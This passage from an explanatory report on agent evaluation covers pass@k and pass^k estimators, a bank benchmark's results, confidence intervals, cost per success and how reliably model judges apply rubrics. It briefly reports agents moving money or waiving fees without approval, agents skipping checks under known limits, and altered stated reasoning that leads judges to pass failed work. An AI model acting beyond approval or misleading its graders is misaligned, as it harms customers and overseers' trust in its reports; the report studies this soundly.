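In practice, $p$ is unknown, and the evaluator has $n$ attempts with $c$ successes. The standard estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. The second formula gives the share of those groups that contain only successes. Each group has a probability $p^k$ of containing only successes, so the share will equal $p^k$ on average. The first formula applies the same reasoning to groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1. With six successes in eight attempts, there are 56 possible groups of three, of which 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is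 20/56, or 36%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because two failures can't fill a group of three.

The simpler method of raising the observed rate $c/n$ to the power $k$ gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average. For example, an agent that passes half the time and makes two attempts will pass both with probability 0.25, only one with probability 0.5, and neither with probability 0.25. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, which averages 0.375 rather than the true pass^2 of 0.25. The standard formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.25. Substituting the observed rate into the formula for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average.

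Researchers first used pass@k for short programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and introduced the estimator above, using 200 attempts per problem. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in the paper that introduced τ-bench, where the agent has to leave a shop's or airline's database in the right state. A company wants the same result for every customer with the same request, so an agent that succeeds only once in eight attempts is of little use. The best agents at the time, such as those using GPT-4o, passed fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 in the shop setting was below 25%.

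### Bank-World

Rupawalla's benchmark has 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one request and no further messages from the user. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it assists a simulated relationship manager who supplies information, approves or refuses actions and sometimes changes the instructions. Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) made eight attempts at each task, 1,600 in total.

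Programs check the bank's records, and GPT-6.1 Sol judges the criteria that need interpretation. The score for a single-turn task is the weighted fraction of criteria met. For a multi-turn task, the programs' checks and the weighted criteria each count for half. For both, missing a mandatory criterion sets the score to zero, and a full pass requires meeting every scored requirement that applies.

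Each task has a reference solution that receives full marks, and Rupawalla confirmed that doing nothing never earns them. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded all the attempts again, it agreed with Sol on whether an attempt was a full pass in 97.8% of single-turn cases and 98.6% of multi-turn cases. But both judges are among the models under test, and Grok plays the relationship manager for all four. Nearly all the multi-turn attempts were too long for the judges to see in full, and Rupawalla didn't measure whether the missing material would have changed any verdicts.

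| Setting | Model | Success rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Gemini | 38.5% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% | 19 of 25 |
| Single-turn | Opus | 42.0% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24% | 17 of 25 |
| Single-turn | Grok | 34.0% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 4% | 20 of 25 |
| Single-turn | Sol | 55.0% | 44.1% | 35.8% | 32% | 20 of 25 |
| Multi-turn | Gemini | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4% | 19 of 25 |
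| Multi-turn | Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8% | 18 of 25 |
| Multi-turn | Grok | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% | 22 of 25 |
| Multi-turn | Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 28.6% | 20% | 14 of 25 |

Many attempts failed after the agent had made the right decision. In 173 of the 574 single-turn attempts where the grader accepted the main decision, the agent didn't complete the required actions. On nine multi-turn tasks that Rupawalla audited for approvals, 41 of the 255 attempts that moved money or waived a fee did so without a matching approval.

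Other failures happened nearly every time. In one task, the agent must credit a customer for returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In another task, it must divide assets among three partners, one of whom is already owed a \$275 receivable. Opus and Sol divided the cash correctly on all eight attempts. Gemini's payments added up to the right total but gave one partner \$165 too much on all eight, so retrying would probably not help it.

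All 32 attempts failed a task about paying suppliers from a credit facility. The agents were probably at fault, since the reference solution passes, although Anthropic warns that when a strong model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is most often broken. The facility had \$7,686.22 available, but 31 attempts ordered payments of \$19,000, the figure an agent would get by ignoring the \$11,313.78 already drawn.

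### Similar averages, different consistency

On single-turn tasks, Gemini and Opus have similar success rates, 38.5% and 42.0%, but their pass^8 is 0% and 24%. The number of passes on each task explains the difference:

| Passes in eight attempts | Gemini: tasks | Opus: tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 |

A common mistake is to calculate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power $k$. For Opus, that would give $0.42^8$, or about 0.1%, instead of the 24% observed. The calculation assumes that every task has a 42% success rate, whereas Opus passed six tasks every time and eight never. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, then

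$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^k,$$

and the two sides are equal (for $k$ above 1) only if every task has the same rate. An agent that always passes one task and never passes another has an average of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%, but $0.5^8$ is 0.4%. The shortcut errs in the other direction for pass@k. It predicts that Opus would pass 98.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, and Opus passed 68%.

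If a bank gave Opus eight separate jobs, each drawn at random from work like these tasks, the chance of completing all eight would be about 0.1%. The 24% is the chance of succeeding in all eight repetitions of one randomly chosen job. The first figure is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to hand over a day's varied work, although it assumes that failures are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that agents running the same model often fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates is invalid.

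The pass^8 scores of 0% and 24% also exaggerate the difference between the two agents. Gemini passed six tasks seven times out of eight, but none of these tasks counts toward its pass^8. An agent with a true success rate of 7/8 on a task would pass all eight attempts about a third of the time, so Gemini could easily pass one or two tasks all eight times in a rerun. Pass^4 is less sensitive to a single failure and still shows that Opus is more consistent, with 27.2% against 12.9% for Gemini. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate to measure consistency separately from ability. The same ratio with pass^4 is 0.34 for Gemini and 0.65 for Opus.

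### How much the tasks leave uncertain

Opus's 42% comes from 200 single-turn attempts. If those attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 49%. Rupawalla's interval is more than twice as wide, from 26.5% to 58.0%, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. After an agent has passed a task seven times, an evaluator learns little from an eighth pass about how the agent would do on other tasks.

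*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, measured how alike such attempts are. In its pilot, the correlation $\rho$ between attempts at the same task was 0.48, where 0 means that they are no more alike than attempts at different tasks and 1 means that they always agree. With $N$ tasks and $R$ attempts at each, the equivalent number of independent attempts is roughly

$$\frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}.$$

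For 25 tasks, eight attempts and that correlation, the result is about 46, not 200.

Rupawalla and *ClawsBench* both use a method called a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows for 25 tasks:

1. Calculate the agent's success rate on each task.
2. Draw 25 tasks at random, allowing repeats, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the success rates of the tasks drawn.
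4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times (20,000 in *Bank-World*).
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest span the 95% interval.

The method is less dependable with few tasks. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which has 15 cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five attempts at each, and treating those attempts as independent would have made the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

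Some evaluators resample the attempts within each task and keep the set of tasks fixed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) does this because all its experiments use the same tasks. The resulting interval shows how much the score on those tasks might change in a rerun, but it does not cover other tasks. For Opus's single-turn results, that uncertainty is about 4 points either way, compared with about 16 points for new tasks of the same kind.

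Opus's results also show that extra attempts at the same tasks do little to improve the estimate of its average success rate. With one attempt at each of the 25 tasks, the margin of error would be about 19 points. Eight attempts reduce it to 16, and infinitely many would reduce it only to about 15.5. With eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, it would be about 8 points. Adding tasks is therefore a better way to get a more precise success rate. Repeating the same tasks mainly shows how consistent the agent is.

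Twenty-five tasks are enough to distinguish only agents whose performance differs widely. Sol led the single-turn tasks with 55.0%, 21 points ahead of Grok and 13 ahead of Opus. Four models, two settings and two measures give 24 pairwise comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if the models were equally good. After adjusting for this, Rupawalla found that Sol's success rate was higher than Grok's, but couldn't establish that it was higher than Opus's. None of the differences on multi-turn tasks was conclusive.

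Two agents' intervals can overlap even when one agent is clearly better. Because both face the same hard and easy tasks, subtracting their success rates task by task and calculating an interval for the average difference is more informative. For Sol and Opus, a rough calculation puts Sol's lead between 1 and 25 points before the adjustment for multiple comparisons.

Detecting small improvements on a fixed benchmark requires repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two single runs of the same agent will differ by less than about 4 points 95% of the time, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points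 may be noise. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce that 4-point margin to about 2 points.

Larger effects take less evidence to detect. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have obvious effects. That is reasonable for a team deciding whether a fix worked, but 25 tasks wouldn't be enough to choose between Gemini and Opus.

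### Reliability as a separate measurement

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as distinct from the average success rate and propose twelve measures of it. The one closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For $N$ tasks, with $\hat p_i$ as the observed success rate on task $i$,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{0.25}\right).$$

The numerator is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is at most 0.25. The expression in brackets simplifies to $(2\hat p_i-1)^2$, so a task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, 0.25 if the agent passes it 75% of the time, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. For the single-turn tasks in *Bank-World*, the formula gives 0.68 for Opus and 0.51 for Gemini.

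An agent that fails every attempt has perfect outcome consistency, so this measure is only useful alongside the success rate. It is also too high on average when there are few attempts per task. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt should score 0, but with five attempts per task it would average 0.2, because some tasks will have four or five matching results by luck.

In the study, researchers tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where possible. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed the format of the data and made some tool calls fail.

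| Group | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Outcome consistency was low for all models; they chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes successes from failures | The match improved; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
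| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, rose only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

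These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, so agents might be more consistent with another harness. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, so large enough gains in accuracy would remove the problem. But at the accuracy these agents had reached, consistency still matters, because a company can route the tasks an agent fails elsewhere only if it can predict which ones they will be.

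### Budgets

Agents can't work indefinitely, so a success rate also depends on how many steps, how much time or how much money each attempt may use. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 100 tasks within 20 steps, 50 within 50 steps and 60 within 200 steps. Agent B solves 40, 45 and 45. With a limit of 20 steps, B leads by 10 points, and with a limit of 200, A leads by 15. (This assumes that the agents don't know the limit. If they do, they may skip checks in order to finish.)

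The type of limit also affects the score. Step limits favor agents that do more in each step. Time limits, such as the ten minutes that Rabanser and colleagues allowed for each GAIA question, make the score depend on the speed of the model provider's servers. Spending limits allow a cheap model more steps than an expensive one, which suits a buyer but makes it harder to compare the models' abilities.

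On single-turn tasks in *Bank-World*, the median number of tool calls per attempt was 27 for Sol, 45 for Opus, 125.5 for Grok and 146.5 for Gemini. A limit of 100 calls would have stopped more than half of Gemini's and Grok's attempts and none of Sol's. Sol had the highest success rate and used the fewest tokens, so using more resources doesn't necessarily mean better work. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 long tasks, reports resource use alongside accuracy and measures how many of an agent's tool calls helped it obtain evidence it needed.

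### Cost per success

The cost of a success is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $a$ to run and $v$ to check, and the success rate is $p$, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{a+v}{p}.$$

Suppose two agents process duplicate invoices:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running an attempt | \$0.50 | \$2.00 |
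| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per success, running costs only | \$1.00 | \$2.50 |
| Cost per success, with \$4 to check each attempt | \$9.00 | \$7.50 |

Agent A is cheaper if checking costs nothing. If an employee has to check every attempt, B is cheaper, because the company pays for fewer checks of failed work. Skipping the checks would widen the gap if mistakes are expensive. If each undetected failure cost the company \$50, each success would cost \$51 with A and \$15 with B.

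When an agent retries failed tasks, the cost per success depends on whether its failures are spread across all tasks or confined to some of them. Suppose the company gives A a second attempt whenever a check finds a failure. Half the invoices need one, so the average cost per invoice rises from \$4.50 to \$6.75. If A has a 50% chance on every invoice, it completes 75% of them within two attempts, and each success still costs \$9.00. But if A always succeeds on half the invoices and never on the rest, every second attempt fails and each success costs \$13.50. A's success rate on first attempts is the same in both cases, so the company can distinguish them only by running A repeatedly on the same invoices.

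### Which measure fits the work

Pass@k is useful when an agent can make several attempts and something can reliably identify a good one, as thorough tests often can in programming. Without a reliable check, much of the benefit disappears. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version of Codex, an early programming model, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 77.5% of them. When the researchers chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, that attempt was correct for only 44.5% of problems, so pass@100 would have greatly overstated what a user without tests could get.

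Failed attempts must also be harmless, as when an agent writes ten versions of a program and discards nine. A bank can't let an agent try a payment ten times, because each attempt could move money.

When an agent makes one attempt and a person reviews its work, the ordinary success rate is the natural measure, along with the cost of the review. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable for unattended work. When nobody checks the result, pass^k is more relevant for a request that recurs in the same form, such as a standard refund. For a stream of different jobs, it is better to estimate the chance that every job succeeds, as in the example of the eight bank jobs.

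Pan and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an agent is reliable must define failure, describe the conditions of use and provide evidence from the exact system in use. A company that changes the model, the prompt or a tool should therefore retest whatever the change affects.

High reliability also takes many attempts to demonstrate. Even if an agent passes a task eight times out of eight, its true success rate could be as low as 69% at 95% confidence. Twenty passes in a row raise this lower bound to 86%. To show that the rate is at least 99%, the agent would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure.

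## Can an AI model apply a rubric reliably?

Most benchmarks with rubrics use a model judge because long rubrics require more grading than people can practically do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took about 500 person-hours to label 2,458 criteria, or 12 minutes per criterion. At that rate, the roughly one million verdicts behind the *DAYJOB* results alone would take 200,000 hours.

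A judge can understand what happened and still misapply a criterion. In a condensed example from Peng and colleagues' data, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets from a certain file or to mention that rule. A user asks for a payment key from the file. The agent refuses, but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. One criterion requires the agent not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret, but the correct verdict was "not met" because the agent had revealed the rule.

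### What the judge sees

The simplest judge receives the user's request, the agent's answer and one criterion, and replies yes or no with a short justification. Peng and colleagues used this design for research reports. Their criteria for coding tasks concern how the agent worked, so the judges read the whole transcript for those tasks. The transcripts averaged 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of a report.

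A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk by inserting single faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was identical for both. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The runs followed a script, so real transcripts are probably harder to check.

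Some judges can look for evidence themselves. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that rely on the material supplied to them with agentic judges, which choose what to check, use tools and base their verdicts on the results. In the case of the supplier that billed twice, a judge that reads only the case note can confirm that the note mentions a refund of \$2,175.60, while one with access to the ledger can also check whether the credit exists. In ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday tasks by Koc and colleagues, the judge inspects the finished files or the state of an application, and *DAYJOB*'s judge also recomputes values. Because these judges are agents themselves, they can open the wrong file or miscalculate.

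Judges also differ in whether they see a reference answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment on exam answers in which small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's value. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less, because each had to solve the problem before grading it. Koc and colleagues nevertheless withhold the reference answer from their judge. That makes sense when several answers are acceptable, since a judge that sees one of them may mark down the others. But the criteria then have to state exactly what the judge should look for.

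A judge model can grade the criteria one at a time or all together. Separate calls make it reread the material for each criterion, but they keep its verdict on one criterion from affecting the next. On a sample of Peng and colleagues' coding transcripts, all six models tested became less accurate when they graded four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The sample probably contained only about 30 unmet criteria, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. For research reports, the changes in accuracy were smaller and included both gains and losses.

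In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three ordinary language models grade essays, chat replies and other short texts, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Grading the whole rubric at once cost roughly 20% to 45% less. The saving could be larger for long transcripts, but combining criteria also harmed grading most on those.

### Comparing judges with people

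To test a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same work without seeing its verdicts. Koc and colleagues did this for GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge in ShellBench, and obtained a human label for 278 criteria:

| | People: met | People: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Judge: not met | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 250 of the 278 criteria (186 met and 64 unmet), or 89.9%. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that the annotators confirmed, which was 186 of 198, or 93.9%. *Recall* is the share of the criteria the annotators considered met that the judge also passed, which was 186 of 202, or 92.1%. The judge also caught 64 of the 76 criteria the annotators considered unmet, or 84.2%, a rate that neither precision nor recall measures.

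The judge marked 71.2% of the criteria as met and the annotators 72.7%, so they would have agreed on about 59.6% by chance. They actually agreed on 89.9%, which gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, of (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or 0.75. Because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict, recall and kappa could be somewhat different for the benchmark as a whole. The judge was least reliable when it marked a safety criterion as unmet. Annotators confirmed only 10 of those 17 verdicts, compared with 81 of its 84 verdicts that a safety criterion was met.

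In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software specifications, a model agreed with human reviewers about as often as they agreed with each other. Two reviewers labeled the same 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single verdict from a model matched a reviewer's label 89.9% of the time on average.

Peng and colleagues set a higher standard by having two groups label every criterion and settling each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. The coding agents had met 83% of their criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

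| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 1,615 | 843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best AI judges come close to the human averages, although those averages slightly overstate human performance because the final labels came from the same two groups. A small model is nearly good enough to grade reports but is much weaker on transcripts. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous, so judges may do worse on a rubric that still contains ambiguous criteria. Newer models may do better.

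These results are better than earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested judges for PaperBench on attempts that people had graded by hand. The judge they adopted, based on o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge scores 1). AgentRewardBench, from the same year, compared 12 judges with expert reviews of 1,302 transcripts from web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge passed had failed according to the experts. The tests used different tasks and units of judgment, so better models probably explain only part of the difference.

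Among the strong judges that Peng and colleagues examined, some often accepted partial evidence as full compliance, while others added requirements that the rubric didn't contain. One coding criterion required the agent's messages to be in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English because the user had written in English. Another judge failed a report for not explicitly calling a software filter a "necessary" safeguard, although the report had explained what the filter did. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 transcripts. The AI judge matched them on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and its most common error was to give full credit for a criterion that the agent had only partly met.

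Telling an AI judge to be strict can make it more or less accurate, depending on the model. On the coding sample, an instruction to require explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. Evaluators therefore have to test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use.

### Judges that agree with each other

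Comparing two AI judges with each other is cheaper than hiring experts, and many benchmarks report only that comparison. On *Bank-World*, for instance, two models agreed on whether an attempt was a full pass in about 98% of cases. Such agreement measures consistency, but the judges could be making the same mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share errors. They compared judges with human ratings on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers, most of which people had rated on scales with several levels. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. For learners' essays, the average kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between a judge and the human rating. The researchers also checked how three ordinary language models had graded the items on which Jev, a specialized judge that returns only probabilities, made its most confident errors. In 96%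 of these cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

Judges' errors seem less alike on yes-or-no criteria for agents' work than on essays. Among the three best-known judges in Peng and colleagues' study, an average of only 16.1% of errors on reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts overlapped. Part of the reason may be that human raters of essays follow conventions that aren't in the written scale, so every judge misses them in the same way. Even so, if overlap means the errors both judges made as a share of those either made, judges erring independently at the same rates would share only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding transcripts.

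Combining several judges' verdicts helps only when the judges make different errors. For *SLR-Eval*, the majority verdict from nine model judgments agreed with the two reviewers about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, no panel was clearly more accurate than its best member.

Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, tested whether better criteria make judges more consistent. Agents turned website designs into working code, and judges from three companies rated how the agents had worked on scales from 1 to 5. Experienced engineers had written a procedure for the work and four scales based on it. The scales refer to events that a judge can see in the transcript, such as whether the agent created a file of reusable style settings before building the page's components. On 92 attempts, the average kappa between judges was 0.60 with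 these scales and 0.46 with eight scales written by a model. (This form of kappa penalizes large differences in rating more than small ones.)

Expert criteria probably helped, but the two sets also differed in the number and content of their scales. Nearly all the improvement came from the Gemini judge agreeing more with the other two, while the kappa between the Claude and GPT judges rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

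The judges agreed much less with a human expert who compared and rated the finished websites. For individual attempts, the kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.08 for the websites and 0.06 for the process ratings. The low process figure is less surprising, since the expert saw the results but not the transcripts. The expert was also only one person, whose taste may be unusual. On average, the judges still rated the Gemini agent below the other two, as the expert did, even though their scores for individual attempts barely predicted the expert's opinion.

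Graders can also disagree because they are measuring different things. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each of 2,010 deliverables from 67 multilingual office tasks. A program checked each deliverable against weighted requirements for its task, and GPT-5.4 scored its overall quality. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.23, and it fell to 0.02 among deliverables that earned at least half the program's points.

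The program gave a high score (0.8 or more) and the judge a low one (0.4 or less) in 415 cases, while the reverse happened in 93. Many of the 415 were long texts, such as analyses of conflicting contracts, which the judge marked down for fluency, coherence or presentation. Without human grades, we can't know which grader was right more often, since a program can miss bad arguments and a judge can mark down correct figures because the prose is clumsy. The judge used one standard prompt for every task, so these results are better evidence about a model's overall impressions than about its grading by rubric.

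### From criterion errors to task verdicts

Suppose a judge wrongly fails a met criterion with probability $a$ and wrongly passes an unmet one with probability $b$. If its errors are independent, an attempt that meets $m$ criteria and misses $u$ gets a clean sheet with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-a)^m\, b^u.$$

For flawless work with 50 criteria and $a$ at 1%, this gives the 61% calculated earlier. The rates in the ShellBench sample are much higher, with $a$ at 16/202 (7.9%) and $b$ at 12/76 (15.8%). At those rates, flawless work with eight criteria, about the average for that benchmark, would pass 52% of the time. Work that missed one criterion would pass 9% of the time, and work that missed three would pass about once in 400 attempts.

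Agreement on whole tasks can still be high, because most failing work fails several criteria and the judge has to detect only one of them. But high agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at tasks with 50 criteria each, 20 meet every criterion and 80 miss several. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of met criteria would pass about 12 of the 20 flawless attempts and almost none of the others. It would give the right verdict on about 92 of the 100 attempts, but the reported success rate would be about 12% instead of 20%.

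Errors also tend to cluster. A judge that misreads a file may get every criterion about that file wrong, and an ambiguous criterion can cause errors on every attempt at one task and none on the others. With 50 criteria and a 1% error rate, a judge makes an average of half an error per attempt. If errors come five at a time, only one attempt in ten contains any, so flawless work passes 90% of the time, compared with 61% if errors are independent.

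ShellBench's results suggest that something like this happens. If the judge's errors were independent and as common as in the sample, even a flawless agent would pass only about 57% of the 100 tasks, counting the ten that programs grade. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% of its attempts at its highest effort setting, so either the errors cluster or the sample contains more of them than usual, which is possible because of how Koc and colleagues selected it. They didn't have people grade whole tasks, so the size of each effect is unknown.

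### Repeating the same verdict

A judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same work again, and how often this happens varies a great deal. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software projects five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges, which graded essays, dialogue and chat, repeated its verdict on only 71 of 82 items. Many of those items used rating scales, where a borderline case can easily move by one level.

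The usual remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on each call, the majority of three independent calls is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If a judge gets a criterion right 80% of the time, taking the majority vote of three independent judgments raises accuracy to about 90%. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

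Peng and colleagues found that taking several votes from a judge can make it more or less accurate. On coding transcripts, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's balanced accuracy by 4.3 points, and most other judges improved by less. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points less accurate on coding transcripts with nine votes than with one, because most of its verdicts were wrong on about a fifth of the criteria. Three to five votes gave most of the benefit, so extra money is probably better spent on having people check a sample of the verdicts.

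### Favoring related models

An AI judge may be too lenient when it grades its own work or that of a model from the same family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using programming problems with known correct verdicts. Each hidden test of a program became a criterion, and judges decided whether the program would pass it. For each judge, the researchers compared how often it marked failed tests as passed for its own programs and for those of unrelated models.

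Most of the 12 judges favored themselves. GPT-5 did so the most, making this error about 20 times as often on its own programs as on other models' programs. Part of that gap could arise because a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty. Both kinds of error were fairly rare, since GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than other judges' verdicts would suggest, which could change the order of two models with close scores.

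Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer has little effect on self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges that ranked answers to medical questions. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the rubric didn't reduce it. A majority vote among judges from five model families worked better. In Pombal and colleagues' tests of simple instructions that a program could verify, the vote reduced self-preference, though some remained, and was at least as accurate as each judge alone.

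The exam experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no family bias, possibly because a judge with the official answer has less to work out. Whether a program passes a test is also objective, but a judge that only reads the code has to predict the result. If a tool can run the test, there is no reason to ask a model. For criteria that do need a model, a second judge from another company is a sensible check, especially when the leading agent and the judge are related, as they are on the *DAYJOB* leaderboard.

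### Taking the agent's word for it

A transcript contains both what the agent did and what it said about its work, and a judge may give too much weight to what the agent said. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only an agent's stated reasoning could cause judges to pass failed attempts, and that better prompts and more computation for the judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

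Peng and colleagues gave their human annotators a useful rule for this: a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it, so the grader should look at the tool call and the result it returned. In the invoice task, an agent's statement that the manager approved the refund wouldn't count unless the approval log contained a matching entry.

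## Can an agent pass without doing the task, or fail after doing it?

Both happen, and the effect on scores can be large. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, while a working agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. An agent can also do everything correctly and still fail because a website has changed since the designers wrote the grader.

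Zhu and colleagues trace such errors to two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the designers want to test. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade shows that the agent really did the task. Together they form a chain:

$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{solves the task} \iff \text{gets a passing grade}$$

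Either link can break in either direction:

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and task don't match | A shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability | A changed website or a wrong instruction stops an able agent |
| Task and grade don't match | False pass: the tests miss a fault in the work | False fail: the tests require something the task never mentioned |

If an agent copies a published answer, its result is correct and the grader is right to accept it, so this shortcut isn't quite a false pass. But the pass doesn't show that the agent could have worked the answer out.

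### The audit of ten benchmarks

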